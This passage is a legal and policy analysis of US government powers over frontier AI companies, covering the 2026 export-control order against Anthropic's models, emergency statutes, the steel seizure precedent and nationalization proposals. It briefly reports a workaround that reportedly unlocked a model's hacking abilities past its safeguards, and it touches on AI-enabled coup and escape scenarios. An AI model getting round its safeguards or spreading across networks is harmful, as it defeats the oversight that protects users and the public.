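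On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time, and that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

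Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided no way to appeal.

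### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Unlike the main parts of the Defense Production Act, it does not expire, and the government can use it without declaring an emergency. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a rule requiring a license to export certain items to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, and exporters check whether their sales are covered.

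BIS can impose a license requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter. The letter identifies the kind of transaction that now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step toward a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

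A second rule extends export controls to releases inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An American firm that shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California office has legally exported the design to China. The term "foreign person" covers nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including students and skilled workers on temporary visas.

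Because of these rules, an order about foreigners closed the models to everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection in Ohio does not show that a user is a citizen, and many requests come through other companies' software, so Anthropic cannot see who the user is. Even a good check would not have been enough. For example, if a model had 100 million users and half were foreign persons (invented numbers), a check that caught 99% of them would still let 500,000 through, each a possible violation. Willful violations of ECRA carry penalties of up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could apply for licenses, but the licensing system was built for shipments to named buyers and does not suit a consumer service.

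### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking ability gives some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using that ground to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

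The harder question is whether a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

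The government has two decent replies. First, officials could argue that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Second, Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks. That argument would support a ban on particular dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreigners, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

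The order looks legally strongest when applied to foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest when applied to ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people it cut off. The Harvard essay finds that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, would have been an even weaker basis for the order.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, collected in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the steps that section 4817 requires, including consultation between agencies and public notice, before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler testified in July that an is-informed letter needed no interagency review, but that does not establish that the department could skip the steps required for the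 other ground Lutnick had cited, that the models were an emerging technology.

No judge ruled on these legal questions while the models were offline. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. ECRA limits challengers' options by exempting decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to contest an agency's reasoning. Legion argued mainly that the department had exceeded its powers. An appeal in a similar future suit filed in Washington would go to the D.C. Circuit, whose majority deferred to the Pentagon in September.

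### The case for acting that Friday

The best argument for the order is its speed. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and if its safeguards had failed, each day of delay would have given attackers another day with a powerful tool. An ordinary regulation takes months. The letter went out about a day after Jassy's reported call, and the models were offline within hours of receiving it. Sacks described export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. Some Europeans saw the shutdown as a weapon against them. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, allowed that the concern behind the order might be legitimate, or the order disproportionate, but he did not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

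It is harder to judge whether the danger was real. Amazon's report described software flaws that Fable had found and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But a senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities in Fable. The public evidence favors Anthropic, because its tests are specific enough for others to repeat and the government published nothing comparable, though officials may have relied on material they could not release.

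Semafor reported a different worry, that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This would explain why the letter covered Mythos, although the reported bypass concerned Fable, and why it relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. But if this was the real reason, a narrower letter naming the partner would have dealt with the problem.

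### An unpublished order to one company

Most of the criticism concerned how the government acted. Lutnick did not publish the letter, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy several days later. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a problem. Customers in other countries did not know which models they might lose next, or when. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that Washington uses blunt remedies because it has no proportionate ones and no standard process for judging the security of frontier models.

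The government also appeared to single Anthropic out. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of his break with the company. Similar hostile statements helped persuade Judge Lin, in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's label, that officials had retaliated. But OpenAI also met resistance, which weakens the evidence of favoritism. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its own. That difference might reflect a grudge, or just the fact that OpenAI's model came out two weeks later, when everyone had seen that the government could order models offline.

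In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but argued that the order met none of those tests. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days earlier Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic also warned that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

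A statute of that kind would still need to allow quick action, since a dangerous model can do harm before a hearing takes place. Congress could let an official suspend a model at once, provided that the official gives the company written reasons within days and the suspension lapses unless a judge or an expert panel confirms it. Lutnick's order imposed an immediate suspension but provided for neither written reasons nor a lapse without confirmation.

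### A standing threat

The episode gave companies a new reason to cooperate with the voluntary system that Trump had set up ten days before the letter. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked in July whether the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the result as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

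Anthropic's concessions show how much the government can obtain with such a threat. Besides its promises to Lutnick, the company offered officials early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a significant share of computing power for government research. The government might get similar access to computing power through a set-aside under the Defense Production Act, but probably only after a court fight, whereas Anthropic offered it within 18 days. But Anthropic was unusually vulnerable because it had recently filed for a stock-market listing and, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

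In October Emil Michael openly threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that refused to work with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael was the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei before the February ultimatum, and by October he also sat on Trump's task force on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, dates the report to October 19 and adds that he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. His warning went further than Lutnick's letter, at least in its wording. The June order responded to a reported flaw in a particular product. Failure to cooperate is a much broader ground, and ECRA does not list it as a reason to require a license. An official who cited it publicly would give the company's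 lawyers an argument that the security rationale was a pretext.

### What an export order misses

The June order worked because Anthropic was selling the models to the public. It did not restrict training, so Anthropic could have kept building a successor to Mythos throughout the 18 days, and employees who were citizens or permanent residents could have kept using Mythos for research. A government worried about AI speeding up AI research would care most about that internal use. A similar order against a lab that was automating its own research might have freed computing power for that research by cutting off customers.

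The order also did not cover any other developer, including foreign ones. The regulations exempt publicly available software, so they mostly do not cover models with published weights either. The Harvard essay suggests that even Anthropic might have claimed that exemption for Fable.

Export law could slow down training in one way. If BIS sent a letter covering the weights and technical details of a model still in development, the deemed-export rule would bar foreign employees from working on it without a license. The department's legal position is also strongest here, since the weights are plainly technology and the employees plainly receive them. Frontier labs depend heavily on foreign researchers, so such a letter could halt much of a project in a day, even if it didn't mention training.

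Barring foreign staff would be a poor way to make a project safer. Rozenshtein warned in June that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick exempted them only after two weeks. The Americans who remained could carry on with fewer colleagues to check their work. Some of those sent home might take what they know to a lab in another country, which export controls exist to prevent.

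## The emergency tariffs ruling and the limits of broad emergency statutes

Lutnick took Anthropic's models offline in June without declaring an emergency. The broadest US economic emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, does require a declaration. In 2025 President Trump used it to tax imports from almost every country, and on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it did not give him the power to do so. By then the oldest tariff emergency had lasted 384 days. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how broadly judges will let a president interpret an old emergency statute, and of how long he can benefit from that interpretation while they decide.

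### What Trump claimed

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared illegal drugs from abroad an emergency and announced tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese ones. On April 2 he declared another emergency over trade deficits and added a tariff of at least 10% on nearly all trading partners. He could change the rates whenever he liked. Within about a week he raised the new tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and a day later to 125%.

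The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Trump based his tariffs on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". No president had used them to impose a tariff before.

Small businesses and 12 states sued. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, and a federal appeals court agreed in August by seven votes to four. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains, the lower courts put their decisions on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, almost nine months after the government first lost in court.

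### What the justices decided

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices agreed that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. Many statutes give officials the power to regulate, but the government could not name one in which that power included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

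Those six justices split over the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Court had used the doctrine to strike down the Covid eviction ban, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Roberts thought the tariffs were far larger than any of these, citing the government's statement to the Court that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

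An administration that used an old statute to act against AI could make the same mistake. It would naturally justify the order by telling a court that AI was about to transform the economy, which comes close to admitting that the order raises a major question.

Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He pointed out that President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 under similar words in an earlier law, and that a court had upheld it. He also found it odd that a president can still use IEEPA to block every import from China but cannot impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them. This distinction matters for AI because a president responding to an AI crisis would mostly need powers to block and prohibit, which the ruling did not restrict.

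The ruling also left the reach of the major questions doctrine unsettled. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply it to foreign affairs, made up of the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine. He wondered whether Roberts' version would apply only to this case. But the dissenters have applied the doctrine to domestic policy before, so a president who used an old law against an American company at home would probably face six justices willing to demand clear authorization from Congress.

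### How an emergency starts and ends

To invoke IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and name the statutes he intends to use. He does not need a vote of Congress, and the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that judges could not review his declaration. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which requires only notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

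Congress can end an emergency sooner, but only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The original act let the two houses end one without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court decision on such arrangements made that unworkable, and Congress rewrote the clause in 1985. In practice, opponents now need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

IEEPA also requires that the emergency concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The act exempts some dealings, including personal communications and "informational materials", a category Congress created to protect the trade in books, films and news.

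### Blocking foreign access to a model

A president who wanted to stop foreigners from using a frontier model could easily find a foreign threat to cite, such as hackers abroad who use the model or rivals who copy it by distillation. He might not need to declare a new emergency. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers.

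The exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, and a court could easily decide that the exemption covers them. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and by the end of October judges in Washington and Philadelphia had blocked the resulting bans, partly because of this exemption. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

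A ban on sending model weights abroad would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The Institute for Law & AI is unsure whether the exemption covers weights, but notes in a discussion of free speech that weights instruct a computer and that people cannot read them. The government could make the same argument about the exemption. An order that named particular foreign companies would also be easier to defend than one that cut off everyone, because it would resemble the sanctions presidents have imposed under IEEPA for decades.

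### Freezing a chip deal

IEEPA is best suited to blocking exports, such as an American firm's sale of 100,000 AI chips to a data center owned by a foreign state. The buyer would have an interest in the property, the chips would fall outside the act's exemption for information, and the act expressly allows the president to block a transaction while officials investigate it. Presidents used IEEPA to keep the whole export control system running from 2001 to 2018, after the statute behind it had lapsed.

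The Commerce Department could stop a shipment of AI chips without an emergency declaration, as it did in August 2022 when it sent Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, an "is-informed" letter about sales to China and Russia. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would let the government freeze the rest of the deal, including payments, financing and any rental of computing power in place of the hardware. An order could take effect the same day. Since the president can renew the emergency every year, the buyer would have little reason to wait for it to end.

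### Stopping a training run at home

Emergency powers of this kind would be hardest to use against an American company training a model in Texas on chips it owns. Officials would have to show that the danger came substantially from abroad, which would not be the case if the model were dangerous because of how it behaves. They could argue that a foreign state might steal the weights, but the obvious remedy for that is better security.

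They would also need a foreign interest in the property they targeted, but under the act "any interest" is enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity on the ground that foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. A lab with a foreign sovereign wealth fund among its investors might face a similar claim. Still, halting the company's research because of a minority shareholding would be a new and very large use of a law nearly 50 years old, which is what the major questions doctrine is meant to limit.

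An indirect route, through foreign sales, looks more promising. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could require US labs to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. The president might even make a pause in training a condition of foreign sales. This would immediately put pressure on a lab that earns much of its revenue overseas, but not on one that had stopped caring about sales because its models were improving themselves.

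### Section 706 and the data center

Another emergency power, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606), lets a president close or take over communications facilities. At first, it looks as if it might apply directly to the machines that run AI.

Paragraph (c) applies once the president proclaims a war or national emergency. It covers radio stations and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the part about devices in 1951, when officials feared that enemy bombers would home in on American signals. Computer processors emit radiation in that range, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centers used for AI. This is a poor argument because servers are ill-suited to use as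 navigational aids. The institute considers the power unlikely to be used and says applying it to AI would be unprecedented.

Paragraph (d) covers wire communication, including the cables that link a data center to its users. It requires a proclamation of war or the threat of war, so a domestic AI emergency would not be enough. A president who met that condition could cut a data center off from the internet under a fairly straightforward reading of the law. That would stop customers from using a model and might contain one that was spreading across networks, but a training run inside the building could continue. To stop the run, the government would have to claim that the computers themselves were part of the communications facility, take control of them, and compensate the owner.

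### Powers that outlast their reasons

An old objection to emergency powers in general is that they tend to outlast the emergency and strengthen whoever holds them. There is plenty of evidence for this. Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, has counted more than 120 statutory powers that a president can gain by declaring a national emergency.

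Gorsuch warned that unless courts demand clear authorization, Congress might find it almost impossible to get back powers it had given away. Those powers also pass to the next president. According to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, he thought a ruling for Trump could have let a future Democratic president put tariffs on gasoline cars to fight climate change.

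AI may make the objection stronger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would need far fewer people. One danger the paper describes is a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. An emergency order that withdrew a frontier model from the public and reserved it for the executive branch could create that situation, even if the president who signed it only wanted to prevent a disaster.

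But if a government did nothing, the same systems would stay with the company that built them, and the three authors worry about company executives as well as heads of state. If a government has to act, it is more useful to ask whether anyone outside the executive branch could see what it was doing with the model and make it stop.

### Time limits and review on the record

Defenders of emergency statutes argue that the law already contains checks on the president. Kavanaugh cited IEEPA's one-year limit, exemptions and reports to Congress, and argued that Congress can also refuse to fund a president's actions.

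The one-year limit on emergencies has restrained presidents very little, because they can renew an emergency by notice. It would restrain them even less in an AI crisis, since the key decisions may all be made in under a year. Votes in Congress have not been much more effective. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the Covid national emergency in April 2023, but President Biden already planned to end it the next month. Congress's control of spending would also be a weak check, because ordering a company to stop training costs the government almost nothing.

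Judges did better, but slowly. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs after the ruling, and the government began refunding them. The National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* reports that the government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers. By early August it had repaid about $100 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump administration refunds roughly US$100 billion in tariffs* (2026). The government is still appealing an order to refund importers that never sued. On November 12, Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) reported that lawyers for a class of importers had asked for automatic refunds to everyone eligible. A lab that lost a year to an unlawful order would be harder to compensate, because its rivals would have spent that year training models.

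Soon after the ruling, Trump imposed a 10% tariff under a different law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, although his own lawyers had earlier told a court that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*, a divided trade court held the new tariff unlawful on May 7, an appeals court suspended that decision, and the tariff ended in July when its 150 days ran out. The administration then used section 301 of the same act to put tariffs on 60 economies.

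The 150-day limit is the only check in this history that worked on schedule. Under section 122, only Congress can extend a tariff, so the president could not renew it with a notice. Section 301 at least required officials to make findings about each economy. The Brennan Center has urged Congress to put a similar limit on national emergencies, which would lapse after 30 days unless both houses approved them. A 30-day limit on an AI order would matter within a window of months, while still giving officials time to act first and explain afterwards. A lab that disliked the order would also have an obvious strategy of complying for a month and lobbying Congress not to vote.

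## The 1952 steel seizure and proposals to nationalize AI companies

Compulsory orders, export licenses and asset freezes leave an AI company's ownership unchanged. To own the company, a government would have to seize it or buy it. The leading US case on whether a president can seize a company is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he seized most of the country's steel mills. A president who tried to nationalize an AI lab by executive order would have to overcome that precedent.

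### Fifty-five days in 1952

The seizure grew out of a dispute over wages. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the government controlled prices. A federal board recommended a raise for steelworkers, but the companies refused to pay it unless they could charge more for steel than officials would allow. The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. On the evening of April 8, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops.

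Very little changed at the mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage them for the government, and the workers stayed on the job. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and said it could choose a different course, but Congress did nothing. The companies sued at once. A trial judge ruled against Truman on April 29, and an appeals court suspended that ruling a day later. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and decided it on June 2, after the government had held the mills for 55 days. The tariff case took far longer, which suggests that courts can move quickly when the government is occupying private property.

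The vote was six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found that neither authorized the seizure. When Congress rewrote labor law in 1947, it considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Two other statutes, one of them part of the original Defense Production Act, did allow seizures, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had followed neither. They called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. An administration facing an AI emergency would be tempted to make the same argument. The three dissenters thought a president could keep military supplies flowing until Congress had time to act.

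Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then struck for 53 days and won a raise, and the companies got a price increase.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
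2. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president can rely only on powers the Constitution gives to him alone, and judges should examine the claim with caution.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress, because Congress had written procedures for seizing property and Truman had ignored them. He also suggested that the Framers left out a general emergency power because they suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

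If a president seized an AI lab, the government would presumably argue that Congress had never considered the question, which would put the case in the zone of twilight. The company would have a good argument that Congress had considered it, because Congress let the DPA's seizure power expire in 1953 and has renewed the rest of the act many times since without restoring it. The government's best precedent would be a 1981 case about the Iran hostage settlement, in which the Supreme Court treated decades of silence from Congress as consent. But presidents had been settling claims against foreign governments during those decades, and they have no comparable history of taking over companies.

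### Seizures that Congress had authorized

Woodrow Wilson had an easier time taking over the railroads in 1917 because Congress had passed a law in August 1916 that let the president take control of transportation systems in wartime. When railroad congestion held up coal and munitions, Wilson issued a proclamation on December 26, 1917, and the government took control two days later. In March 1918, Congress set the compensation, guaranteeing each railroad its average income over three earlier years. The owners got their lines back in March 1920, almost 16 months after the fighting stopped.

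In June 1943 Congress gave Franklin Roosevelt the power to seize plants and mines that produced war materials, but companies could still dispute what the law covered. In December 1944 Roosevelt sent the army into the stores of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied wartime labor rulings. A month later a trial judge held that the law did not cover a retailer. An appeals court reversed him in June 1945, after the army had run the stores for more than five months.

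Several seizure laws are still in force. The one Wilson used, now 10 U.S.C. 2644, covers only transportation systems, so it would not apply to an AI lab. Another 1916 law lets the president take over a factory whose owner refuses to fill military orders, but only when the country is at war or war is imminent.

The closest fit is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (50 U.S.C. 3816), the second of the two statutes that Truman did not follow. The president can use it without a war or a declared emergency. The president first orders articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If the owner of a plant that can make them refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and run it to produce them, paying fair compensation.

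Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic resembled the situation the law covers, since the Pentagon made a demand and the company refused. But the law applies to "articles or materials", and access to an AI model looks more like a service. The law also lets the government take over a facility, while many developers run their models in data centers owned by others. Because its purpose is production, the law would be as poor a basis as the DPA for stopping a training run.

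### What a taking would cost

Congress could solve these problems by passing a statute that named AI companies. The Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation. Courts accept almost any public purpose as a reason for taking property, so the argument would mostly be about the price, normally what a willing buyer would pay on the day of the taking. The transfer would not have to wait for payment or agreement on the price. Owners can sue for the money afterwards, which often takes years.

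The cost could be enormous. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the public take half of the country's large AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values that half at $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. His bill also covers chipmakers, so the leading labs alone would cost less, but probably still hundreds of billions of dollars each.

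If investors came to believe that transformative AI was months away, the companies' shares would be most expensive just when the government wanted to buy them. An order like the one that took Fable and Mythos offline in June would lower the price, but the owners would argue that the government had driven down the price of something it was about to buy. When setting compensation, courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project.

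The government can take some assets much more easily than others. Under a 1931 law, it gains ownership of land and buildings, including data centers, as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the price, provided Congress has authorized the purchase. It may already use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for payment. Model weights are probably trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated in 1984 as property that the government may have to pay for. Unlike a steel mill, weights can be copied, so officials could take a copy and leave the original with the company. A court would then have to decide how much the company had lost.

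Short of a draft, the government could not force researchers to stay at a nationalized lab, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor. Truman did not face this problem, because his order gave the steelworkers a reason to stay at work and the managers had nowhere else to run a steel mill. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is a better guide to how AI researchers might respond. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board gave way within five days. Nationalization might even make leaving easier, because researchers are often tied to a company by their shares, which compensation would turn into cash.

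### Control without ownership

Many analysts therefore expect soft nationalization, in which the state gains growing control through contracts, rules, ownership stakes and security demands while the companies stay in private hands. The researchers who proposed the term for AI in 2024 described thirteen sets of levers the US government could use, in four broad groups. The examples in the last column come from 2026.

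| Area | Milder levers | Stronger levers | Closest US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring, resident officials, advisers | Choosing executives, folding labs into a federal agency | Officials working inside major labs |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs, checks on customers | Licenses for training, caps on computing power, research bans | The June order against Fable and Mythos |
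| Security | Cybersecurity rules, audits, clearances | Classified research, limits on where researchers may travel or work | Classified tests of models' hacking ability |
| Ownership | A minority stake, a share with veto rights | A majority stake or full purchase | Talks about a stake in OpenAI |

The researchers argued that the government would combine other forms of control until it had met its security needs, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. Frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private money, and several developers belong to companies too large for the state to buy. Officials would also fear losing the competition that had put the US ahead. The researchers' one scenario of an outright takeover involved a biotech startup whose AI made it easy to design deadly viruses. The government bought out the shareholders at the current valuation, which is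 plausible for a startup but much less so for Google.

One objection is that the term is too broad, since many industries must file reports and admit inspectors without being called nationalized. Another is that the legal and financial obstacles look large only in normal politics, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would get around them. That seems right about Congress, which can change the law and provide the money, but less so about a president acting alone, because the Supreme Court stopped Truman during the Korean War.

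Officials were discussing several of these options by the spring. The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (Wong and Shroff, 2026) reports more talk of the DPA inside the administration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions. The government was already using softer methods, including military contracts, board appointments and federal officials embedded in labs. Some senators had proposed that agencies study "potential nationalization". The legal experts in the article thought that a full takeover would face serious constitutional hurdles, including compensation.

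*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that government control of AI labs is likely to grow in stages. Officials first demand information, then require their permission for some training and releases, then draw the labs into classified work. A takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps disappoint them or a crisis occurs. The triggers might be a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a model, or a shock from China. The article predicts that control will grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, and the Fable dispute followed that pattern.

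### Stakes in companies that agree

Government ownership has meanwhile become common in other industries. By June 2026, the Trump administration held stakes in about 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government had become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials.

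The legal basis for a government stake varies with the deal, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. In August 2025, Intel gave the government a 9.9% stake in return for release from some of its promises to build factories and faster payment of grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing. The Pentagon probably relied on Title III of the DPA for its stake of up to 15% in MP Materials. For U.S. Steel, officials used their power to block foreign takeovers, letting a Japanese company buy the firm on condition that the US government received a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, such as moving jobs or cutting planned investment.

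No statute clearly authorized these stakes. In 2022 Senators Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed making equity a condition of CHIPS Act grants, but the Senate never adopted the proposal. A court that followed Jackson might read that as a refusal, though a weaker one than Congress's decision on labor disputes in 1947, because the proposal would have required equity stakes and the law did not forbid them. The question has not reached a judge because Intel agreed to the deal and had no reason to sue. Trump announced the stake on August 22, 15 days after he called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive and 11 days after they met.

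The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may prevent larger acquisitions, because it lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. Intel still makes chips for customers, so the government can argue that Intel isn't acting as an agency. A frontier lab that officials ran to control a dangerous technology would be much closer to one. According to Lawfare, the government might avoid the 1945 act by using DPA Title III, which lets the president make purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law". That option would disappear if Title III lapsed in December.

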